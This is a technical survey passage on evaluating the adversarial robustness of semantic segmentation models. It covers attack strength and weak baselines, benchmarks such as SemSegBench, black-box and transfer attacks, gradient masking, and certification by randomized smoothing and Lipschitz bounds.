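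Rony and colleagues say their results contradict this study. They cite its mIoU as about 50% at 1/255 and report 2.1% at 0.55/255 in their own tests with ALMA prox. But 50% is near the top of the earlier study's figures. On Cityscapes, only PSPNet comes close, with 48.9% under FGSM. Under the iterative attack, PSPNet scores 40.2% and the other five networks score between 22.6% and 31.4%.

The models and images also differ. Rony and colleagues ran 500 iterations on a DeepLabV3+ at full resolution, whereas Arnab and colleagues halved the images' height and width, which lowered PSPNet's clean mIoU from 79.7% to 74.4%. Still, the attack probably accounts for most of the gap. At 0.25/255, Arnab and colleagues left PSPNet with an mIoU of 58.5%, while Matyasko and colleagues attacked an ordinary Cityscapes PSPNet with a smaller backbone and left only 6.5% of the pixels correct.

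### Whether the ranking survives

Even within the study, the networks rank differently under different attacks. The table gives the mIoU, in per cent, of six of the nine Pascal VOC networks at 8/255.

| Network and backbone | Clean | FGSM | Iterative FGSM | Iterative, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeplab v2 multiscale, ResNet | 73.9 | 39.2 | 20.9 | 15.5 |
| FCN8s, ResNet | 68.8 | 32.0 | 14.2 | 18.2 |
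| PSPNet, ResNet | 75.9 | 29.2 | 7.8 | 11.1 |
| Deeplab v2 single-scale, ResNet | 73.3 | 27.7 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| FCN8s, VGG | 68.7 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 10.4 |
| Dilated Context, VGG | 70.4 | 17.2 | 11.9 | 5.6 |

PSPNet ranks third of the nine networks under FGSM and seventh under one iterative attack. The multiscale Deeplab v2, which combines predictions made at three image sizes, is the most robust network overall. Its lead over the single-scale version is 11.5 points under FGSM but only 7.8 and 4.2 points under the two iterative attacks. ResNet's advantage over VGG is more consistent, at least for FCN8s, where the ResNet version scores higher under all three attacks.

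Ten iterations are too few to show which architectures are more robust. Stronger attacks reduce ordinary models' scores to about zero at this budget, so the table may mostly show which networks take more iterations to break. Architectures could still differ in robustness at budgets below 1/255. On Pascal VOC, Rony and colleagues needed a median perturbation norm of 0.32/255 for a DeepLabV3+ and 0.51/255 for HRNetV2. They did not attack any of the networks in the older ranking, so it is unclear whether that ranking would hold at such small budgets.

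### How baselines become weak by accident

Researchers who propose a new attack have to compare it with older ones. If the older attacks have no public code, the researchers must rebuild and tune them, and any mistake that weakens an older attack makes the new one look better.

Croce and colleagues report in an appendix that they searched for the best step size for SegPGD and CosPGD at 4/255 and 8/255 and extrapolated to the other budgets. They used 0.003 at 4/255, 0.005 at 8/255 and 0.006 at 12/255. The largest gaps between their own attacks and these baselines are at 12/255, where they had not tuned the step size. A step of 0.006 is about 1.5 colour levels. Ordinary PGD takes steps of that size for all 300 iterations, whereas APGD can halve its step several times.

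They report trying step sizes of 0.002, 0.003, 0.005, 0.006 and 0.0001. The last may be a misprint for 0.01, the value both original papers used at 8/255. If it isn't, they didn't try the original setting.

The loss may also have changed in the re-implementation. The CosPGD paper computes its cosine weight from softmax probabilities, but the formula that Croce and colleagues print for it applies a sigmoid to each logit separately:

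$$\text{weight} = \frac{\sigma(u_y)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sigma(u_k)^2}}, \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Suppose the true class is road and the logits for road, pavement and car are 2, 8 and −2. Softmax gives this badly misclassified pixel a weight of about 0.002, so it hardly affects the attack's next step, while sigmoid gives it a weight of 0.66. If the experiment used the printed sigmoid formula, its version of CosPGD may have been much closer to plain cross-entropy than the original. The formula may reflect advice from the CosPGD researchers, whom Croce and colleagues consulted.

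For both baselines they kept the iterate with the highest loss for each image, which is usually better than keeping the last one. But with softmax weights, CosPGD's loss falls again once a pixel is badly misclassified, so the loss may peak before the attack has flipped the most pixels. A tester can avoid this by counting the wrong pixels at each iterate and keeping the iterate with the most, since the forward pass already produces the predicted segmentation map.

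Matyasko and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty by running every loss with the same optimiser and number of iterations. Their own attack still had one advantage, because they chose its schedule on validation images and don't describe any similar tuning for the other losses.

Attacks adapted from classification can be far too weak to measure a segmentation model's robustness. Rony and colleagues ran iterative FGSM for 20 iterations at each step of a search for the smallest sufficient ε. On an ordinary DeepLabV3+ for Pascal VOC, the median perturbation norm was 146/255, which is larger than the 128/255 needed to turn any photograph uniformly grey. The ALMA prox attack needed only 0.32/255 on the same model.

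An attack can also be weak because it ignores part of the system. Arnab and colleagues attacked the multiscale Deeplab v2, then applied a random transformation to each attacked image before passing it to the network. JPEG compression and blurring seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. They then averaged the gradient over ten random transformations in each step of the attack. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so they computed the gradient as if compression left the image unchanged. Against this attack, compression and blurring helped only marginally, and random changes of colour didn't help at all.

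Averages can also hide a weak result. Song and colleagues report the benefit of EroSeg training as a mean over several attacks. Their DeepLabV3 for Pascal VOC has a mean mIoU of 40.4% over three attacks but only 26.59% under the strongest, the one an attacker would choose. Adding another weak attack would raise the mean without making the model more robust.

### One model under three attacks

The table shows how large the effect can be for the tiny PIR-AT model for Pascal VOC. It lists the pixel accuracy and class-wise mIoU, in per cent, that Croce and colleagues measured.

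| Budget | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 88.6 / 64.9 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 71.7 / 34.6 |
| 12/255 | 56.6 / 26.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 12/255, a paper that used only this version of CosPGD would report that the model still classifies more than half of the pixels correctly and has an mIoU almost five times as high as under SEA. At 4/255, the budget used in training, all three attacks give nearly the same result.

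At 12/255, model accuracy under CosPGD and SEA differs by 28.5 points. Using Matyasko and colleagues' version of CosPGD reduces that gap by 22 points, so most of it comes from how the two groups implemented and optimised CosPGD.

### SemSegBench

The largest recent benchmark is the segmentation half of *SemSegBench & DetecBench*, from May 2025. Its contact author, Agnihotri, also developed CosPGD. The benchmark covers 76 trained models on four datasets and is built on mmsegmentation, a widely used open-source library of segmentation models. It tests each model against attacks and 15 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and fog.

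The benchmark summarises robustness to attacks with a "reliability measure", the lowest mIoU under PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD, each run for 20 iterations. The measure includes neither SEA nor ALMA prox. It appears to take the lowest of the three test-set scores, which is a weaker test than choosing the most damaging attack for each image.

At a perturbation budget of 8/255, almost all the models fail completely, and the paper describes this budget as too strong for studying how robustness relates to other properties. The finding that these models fail holds even though the attacks are short, because a model that fails after 20 iterations would also fail a stronger test.

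A smaller budget would separate the models better. On an ordinary Pascal VOC model, Croce and colleagues found that SEA left 70.0% of pixels correct at 0.25/255, 31.1% at 0.5/255 and 4.9% at 1/255. The choice of attack also matters in this range, since CosPGD left 46.9% correct at 0.5/255.

*SemSegBench & DetecBench* instead uses the ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared colour changes. Under ℓ₂ attacks, models with a higher clean mIoU also tend to be more robust, and large versions of SegFormer and InternImage keep some of their performance. Results under the two norms can't be compared without accounting for the budgets. On a 512 × 512 image, a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255 has an ℓ₂ norm of about 28, so a model may look more robust under ℓ₂ only because the tester chose a much smaller budget. These positive results also depend more on attack strength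 than the failures at 8/255 do.

The paper justifies using 20 iterations by citing earlier work and arguing that 20 are enough to compare models. The evidence for this is mixed. SEA still improved substantially between 50 and 300 iterations on the tiny PIR-AT model, so an attack with only 20 would probably overstate the robustness of similar models.

A weaker attack can also distort the size of the gap between models, even when the ranking stays the same. At 8/255, Croce and colleagues compared two PIR-AT models for ADE20K, a Segmenter and a UPerNet with the tiny backbone. The Segmenter was more accurate by 4.1 points under CosPGD, 10.0 under SegPGD and 6.9 under SEA.

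In the benchmark, models with transformer backbones also handle corruptions better than convolutional networks do. Robustness to corruptions is only loosely related to robustness to ℓ₂ attacks, so a good score on one is little evidence about the other.

RobustBench, the best-known public leaderboard for adversarial robustness, ranks image classifiers. Croce and colleagues mention it as a source of robust backbones. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* lists it as a classification benchmark and describes itself as the first unified tool for testing segmentation models against both attacks and corruptions. This suggests that segmentation had no direct counterpart to RobustBench in 2025.

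### Promptable models

Promptable models such as Segment Anything (SAM) outline whatever object the user indicates with a point, a box or, in some models, a sentence. A small change to this prompt can make the outline less accurate even if the image stays the same.

*BREPS* (2026) tests how much segmentation quality depends on the box a user draws around an object. It collected 25,000 boxes from 2,500 people and found that quality varied widely from user to user. It then tried millions of plausible boxes for each object. Even boxes whose edges differed by a single pixel could give noticeably different IoU.

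An exhaustive search is possible because a box has only four coordinates. If each edge can move by up to 20 pixels in either direction, there are 41⁴ boxes, or about 2.8 million. A tester can try them all and compare an attack's result with the true worst case in that range, which nobody can do for perturbations of a whole image.

*BREPS* also introduces a white-box attack that uses gradients to find realistic boxes that produce especially poor or good results. The researchers used it to compare 15 models on ten general and medical datasets. The attack doesn't change the pixels, so its scores don't measure ℓ∞ robustness.

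An attack designed for one kind of prompt may not work with another. *Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* reports that attacks designed for point and box prompts fail to transfer to models prompted with a sentence, because the type of input differs. It also reports that other segmentation attacks often don't account for variation in wording. An image perturbation that works with "the man on the left" might fail with "the person in the red coat". Anyone testing a promptable model therefore needs to state which prompts the attacker knew and whether the perturbation still works with others.

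### What to look for in a robustness table

For ℓ∞ attacks on ordinary segmentation models, these details help a reader judge the numbers:

- The table should include several budgets, with at least one at the ε used in training. Ordinary models need budgets below 1/255. If the score never approaches zero as ε grows, the attack is probably failing.
- An ordinarily trained model makes a useful control. Strong attacks bring it close to zero at 8/255, so a control that keeps an mIoU of 5% or 10% points to a weak attack.
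- The score should have stopped falling as the number of iterations grows. A drop of several points between 10 and 20 iterations means that the test ended too early. For a model that seems robust, 300 iterations is a reasonable starting point.
- The step size multiplied by the number of steps should be several times ε, so that a colour value can cross the permitted range and turn back. The paper should say how it chose the step size, and whether it did so separately for each attack and budget.
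- More than one loss is needed, and at least one should reduce the influence of pixels that are already wrong. SEA meets this condition. Plain cross-entropy alone does not.
- An iterative attack should never do worse than a single step at the same ε. If it does, the tester may have kept the last iterate or used a poor step size.
- When the paper combines attacks, it should take the worst result for each image. An average over attacks has no clear meaning as a measure of robustness.
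- The paper should say whether mIoU is class-wise or image-wise, how many images it covers, and whether the tester resized them or cut them into tiles.
- For baselines, check whether the researchers used the original code. If they rebuilt an attack, they should first reproduce a published result with it.
- Released weights matter more than any single setting, because they let someone else run a stronger attack.

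## Tests that do not depend on the model's own gradients

All three runs in SEA follow the gradients of the model under test. If those gradients are useless, all three fail and the model looks robust even if it isn't. Researchers call this gradient masking. Black-box attacks avoid the problem by finding a perturbation without using the model's gradients, and certificates do so by proving that no perturbation below a given size can change a prediction.

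### Gradient masking

A defence might round every colour value to one of 16 levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a value almost never alters its rounded version, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But the levels are only 17/255 apart, so a change of 8/255 in a chosen direction moves nearly half of the values to another level. An attacker who computes the perturbation on the same network without the rounding step could well fool the complete system.

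AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, partly to catch defences that mask them. Croce and colleagues left a counterpart for segmentation to future work and warn that SEA may overestimate the robustness of models that mask their gradients. They consider this a minor risk for adversarially trained models, although Croce and Hein had found gradient masking in some classifiers trained for ℓ∞ robustness. The risk is greater for defences that clean the image before segmenting it. Croce and colleagues mention two, one using autoencoders and the other Wiener filters. The developers of these defences tested them only with attacks on a limited budget, and stronger tests have broken similar defences for classifiers.

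If accuracy levels off above zero as ε grows, that is a warning sign that the attack is failing. At a large enough ε the attacker can replace the whole image, so a working attack should bring accuracy to zero. Croce and colleagues used this check to rule out gradient masking when APGD got stuck on their models. The check is not conclusive, because gradients can be informative far from the original image but flat close to it, where an attack with a small ε must stay.

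Gradient masking is also likely if a cruder method, such as a single FGSM step, random noise, or a perturbation computed on another model, does more damage than PGD at the same ε. Poor PGD settings can produce the same result, so the tester should first try other step sizes and more iterations.

### Transfer attacks

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and applies it to the target. If a white-box attack leaves 60% of the pixels correct and a transferred perturbation leaves 40%, the white-box attack failed to find a more damaging perturbation. A failed transfer attack is weak evidence of robustness, because perturbations computed on one segmentation model often don't work on another.

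*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why perturbations made on one segmentation model (the surrogate) transfer poorly to another (the target). First, segmentation models use context, so the target can often recover a disturbed object from its surroundings, such as a motorcycle from its rider. Second, the perturbation overfits to the features the surrogate uses, and heat maps show that different models rely on different parts of the same image.

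SegTrans computes its perturbation on a surrogate model, using only masked copies of the image. To make each copy, it divides the image into 16 cells, keeps a random 32 × 32 square in each and blacks out the rest. On a 512 × 512 image, this leaves about 6% of the pixels. Each iteration sums the cross-entropy gradients from five such copies. Because the perturbation has to work on scattered fragments, it can't depend much on how the surrogate processes the complete scene.

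The table gives results on Pascal VOC at 8/255, with an FCN (an early convolutional segmentation network) as the surrogate. The middle columns show each attack's reduction in mIoU, in points, which Song and colleagues call the attack success rate. Without an attack, the DeepLabV3+ scores 75.6% and the PSPNet 71.5%. The last column is the root mean square change per colour value, calculated from the paper's image quality figures. MI-FGSM is an iterative attack with momentum, and EBAD uses several surrogates.

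| Attack | DeepLabV3+, points lost | PSPNet, points lost | Typical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 37.9 | 23.7 | 3.3/255 |
| SegPGD | 41.3 | 22.7 | 3.3/255 |
| CosPGD | 39.2 | 28.8 | 3.3/255 |
| EBAD | 49.9 | 38.7 | 3.3/255 |
| MI-FGSM | 51.1 | 37.1 | 6.2/255 |
| SegTrans | 62.6 | 43.1 | 7.5/255 |

SegTrans removes the most in both cases, and it beats EBAD by an average of 8.55 points over twelve comparisons. But it changes almost every colour value by nearly the full budget, whereas PGD and EBAD use less than half of it. Some of its lead probably comes from this larger perturbation. MI-FGSM and another attack make similarly large changes, so they are fairer comparisons, and SegTrans beats the better of the two by 0.4 to 15.9 points.

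Song and colleagues claim a success rate of over 50% across 288 combinations of surrogate, target and dataset. This must be an average, since some individual results are as low as about 25 points. The average includes cases where the surrogate and the target are the same model.

The surrogate's backbone explains much of the variation. Against a PSPNet with a ResNet-50 backbone, SegTrans leaves an mIoU of 1.7% when the surrogate is an FCN with the same backbone, 28.4% when it is an FCN with a MobileNet backbone, and 32.0% when it is a PSPNet with a MobileNet backbone. Sharing a backbone therefore helped the attack far more than sharing the rest of the architecture. For a tester who suspects gradient masking, a surrogate with the target's backbone is a better choice, and the target itself without the suspected component is better still.

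### Query-based attacks

A query-based attack needs no surrogate. It sends perturbed images to the target model and uses the outputs to choose which changes to keep. Each query takes only a forward pass but yields very little information. Estimating the loss gradient for a full Cityscapes image one colour value at a time would take about 6.3 million queries, while backpropagation computes it in a single backward pass.

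*Delving into Decision-based Black-box Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Shan and colleagues, 2024) studies the hardest black-box setting, in which the attacker sees only the predicted labels. Many such attacks on classifiers start with a perturbation large enough to cause a wrong label, then shrink it while keeping the label wrong. This fails in segmentation because pixels return to their correct classes as the perturbation shrinks. Successive random changes also interfere with one another, so a pixel misclassified after one change may be classified correctly again after the next.

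The Discrete Linear Attack (DLA) searches only striped perturbations. Every colour value changes by either +ε or −ε, and the sign is constant along each row or column. The attack spends the first fifth of its queries on random stripe patterns and keeps the one that gives the lowest mIoU for that image. It then tries reversing the signs in the whole image, in halves, in quarters and so on, keeping each reversal that lowers the mIoU further.

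Chen and colleagues tested ordinary models at 8/255 on 150 Cityscapes images and 250 ADE20K images. The table gives mIoU in per cent after 50 and then 200 queries.

| Model | Clean | Square Attack | DLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, PSPNet | 77.83 | 48.47 / 49.18 | 2.14 / 2.06 |
| Cityscapes, SegFormer | 80.43 | 56.71 / 52.18 | 18.12 / 17.78 |
| ADE20K, PSPNet | 37.68 | 26.87 / 25.89 | 10.19 / 9.85 |
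| ADE20K, SegFormer | 43.74 | 35.43 / 34.76 | 28.91 / 27.85 |

On the Cityscapes PSPNet, Square Attack did no better than random noise. This result doesn't rule out adding it to SEA later, because the attack usually uses thousands of queries on classifiers.

DLA hardly improves between 50 and 200 queries. On the Cityscapes SegFormer it had reached 18.89% after ten queries, only two of which it used to choose a stripe pattern. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the stripes, which these models handle badly, and little from the search. Chen and colleagues conclude that SegFormer is the most robust of their five models, but ALMA prox broke another SegFormer with a median perturbation of 0.33/255. Chen and colleagues did not test any adversarially trained models, so it is unclear whether DLA could expose a defence that masks its gradients.

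Attackers can also combine queries with surrogates. *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction* (2023) introduces EBAD and describes attacks on PSPNet and DeepLabV3 at 8/255 with up to six surrogates and 20 queries. All the surrogates and some of the targets have ResNet-50 backbones, which probably makes the transfer easier.

### Randomised smoothing

A model that withstands every attack tried may still fail against a stronger one. A certificate instead gives a lower bound on robustness. The main certification method for large segmentation models is randomised smoothing. *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted it from image classification.

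The method makes many copies of an image, adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to each, segments them all and lets the copies vote on the label of every pixel. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gives a pixel its most common label. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the vote can't change much. In the worst case, p falls to

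$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and ‖δ‖₂ is the ℓ₂ norm. The label keeps its majority as long as this value is above one half. If p is greater than a threshold τ, the label is therefore safe within the radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau).$$

With σ = 0.25, or about 64 colour levels, and τ = 0.75, R is 0.25 × 0.674, or about 0.17.

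In an image of two million pixels, some will always be unstable under noise, typically where two objects meet. If the certificate had to cover every pixel, a single unstable one could reduce the radius to zero. Fischer and colleagues therefore let the model abstain on pixels where no label has a probability above τ, and certify only the rest.

The other difficulty is that the tester can't observe p, only count votes, and chance could produce enough votes to certify a pixel whose p is too low. The SegCertify algorithm guesses each pixel's label from ten noisy copies of the image, then tests the guess on 100 new ones. For each pixel, it computes how likely the observed number of votes would be if p were only 0.75. A 0.1% risk of error at each pixel could produce about 2,000 false certificates on a Cityscapes image, so Fischer and colleagues limit the risk of any error in the whole image to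 0.1%.

The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted risk by the number of pixels. Each pixel must then pass at a level of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which takes at least 98 of the 100 votes even though τ is only 0.75. The Holm correction is less strict because it tests the pixels with the clearest votes first and divides the risk only by the number still to be tested. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough. With 100 copies, neither correction could certify any pixel at a τ much above 0.8, even with a unanimous vote, so larger radii need either more copies or more noise.

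The table shows results for 100 Cityscapes images. The network is an HRNetV2 trained on noisy images, and "scale" means the size at which it processes each copy.

| Scale | σ | Copies | τ | Radius R | Certified accuracy | mIoU | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.25 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 88% | 59% | 11% |
| Full | 0.33 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 78% | 43% | 20% |
| Full | 0.50 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 34% | 6% | 40% |
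| Half | 0.50 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 86% | 54% | 10% |
| Quarter | 0.50 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 38% | 20% |

An ordinary HRNetV2 reaches an accuracy of 97% and an mIoU of 81% at full scale, so the accuracy in the first row is 9 points lower and the mIoU is 22 points lower. Shrinking the copies helps at high noise levels because it averages away some of the noise. On Pascal Context, which has 59 scored classes, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.17 is only 55%, and the method abstains on 22% of the pixels.

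The certificate applies to the vote, not to the network alone, so anyone who wants the guarantee has to run the vote on every image. At full scale this took 93 seconds per Cityscapes image, compared with half a second for a single prediction.

### Coarser labels in place of abstentions

When a pixel's label fluctuates, it often switches between related classes, such as car and truck. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing*, use this to reduce abstentions. They arrange the classes in a hierarchy and use the first few noisy copies to find pixels whose two leading classes are close. For those pixels, they take the vote over broader labels, such as vehicle, which are easier to certify.

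| Dataset | Abstained, SegCertify | Abstained, with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 7.3% | 5.2% |
| ACDC (driving in bad conditions) | 21.8% | 16.4% |
| Pascal Context | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| COCO-Stuff (171 classes) | 21.7% | 14.2% |

A broad label is less informative, and a method could certify everything by calling every pixel "object". Anani and colleagues therefore give a correct label less credit the more classes it covers. On Cityscapes, a label that covers three of the 19 classes gets 0.63 of a point. By this measure, the hierarchy raises the score only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.90 on Cityscapes and from 0.52 to 0.54 on COCO-Stuff. On Cityscapes, it lowers the abstention rate at object boundaries from 19.3% to 13.7%, which is still far above the 3.7% elsewhere.

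### Certificates without sampling

Formal verification, which computes bounds on a network's output for all permitted inputs, avoids sampling but doesn't scale. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, even the leading verification competitions include only segmentation networks with fewer than a million parameters. The paper instead constrains every layer of a DeepLabV3-like network so that the output can change by at most L times the ℓ₂ norm of the change in the input, where L is the Lipschitz constant.

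If the highest logit at a pixel exceeds the next by a margin m, the smallest change in ℓ₂ norm that closes the gap lowers one and raises the other by m/2 each. The pixel's prediction therefore cannot change within a radius of m/(√2 L) around the input, where L is the network's ℓ₂ Lipschitz constant. An attack with an ℓ₂ budget of ε can flip several pixels only if the squares of their radii add up to no more than ε². If 10,000 pixels each have a radius of 0.01, an attack with a budget of 0.17 can flip at most 289 of them.

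This certificate takes one forward pass. On 1024 × 1024 pixel Cityscapes images, it guarantees 81.80% accuracy at an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1 and 77.34% at 0.17, in about 0.1 seconds per image. SegCertify reached 83.13% and 84.84%, counting abstentions as errors, but took about 62 seconds per image. A later smoothing method, which uses the fact that each pixel depends mostly on nearby parts of the image, uses 153,600 noisy copies of each image and takes about 20 minutes.

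A guarantee that is quick to compute can still be too weak to use. The same paper tests a network that marks polyps in endoscopy images. At an ℓ₂ budget of 0.1, the certificate guarantees only that the network misses at most 61% of the polyp pixels.

### The gap between certificate and attack

These radii are ℓ₂ norms, while most attacks on segmentation models use the ℓ∞ norm. For an image with D colour values,

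$$\|\delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{D}\,\|\delta\|_\infty,$$

with equality when every value changes by the same amount. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 values, whose square root is about 887. An ℓ₂ radius of 0.17 therefore covers all perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of up to 0.17/887, which is about 0.05/255. For a full Cityscapes image, the figure is below 0.02/255.

The usual budget of 8/255 is about 160 times larger. Certifying it with τ = 0.75 on the smaller image would require a σ of about 41, but the full range of a colour value is only 1. No network could recognise anything under that much noise. The guarantee allows larger changes per value when the attacker changes only a few values. At a radius of 0.17, one value can change by 43 colour levels, or 100 values can each change by about 4.

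Even ordinary models withstand most perturbations of 0.05/255. Under SEA at 0.25/255, five times that size, an ordinary Pascal VOC model still classified 70% of the pixels correctly. Smoothing at this noise level therefore proves robustness to attacks that would rarely have succeeded anyway, at least for ℓ∞ perturbations.

Comparing both bounds under the same norm avoids the need to convert between norms. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* includes such a comparison on 500 photographs of pets, using the worst result from three attacks for each image. The certified and measured accuracies are close at small ℓ₂ budgets, but the gap widens as the budget grows. The certificate is pessimistic because it allows for every change in the logits of a given size, including changes that no image could produce. The attacks may also have missed stronger perturbations,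 since one of them, PDPGD, did badly against strongly robust models in ℓ∞ tests.

No comparable lower bound exists for adversarially trained models at the usual ℓ∞ budgets. SEA gives an upper bound of 71.7% on the tiny PIR-AT model's worst-case accuracy at 8/255, but none of these certification methods could prove that this accuracy is much above zero.
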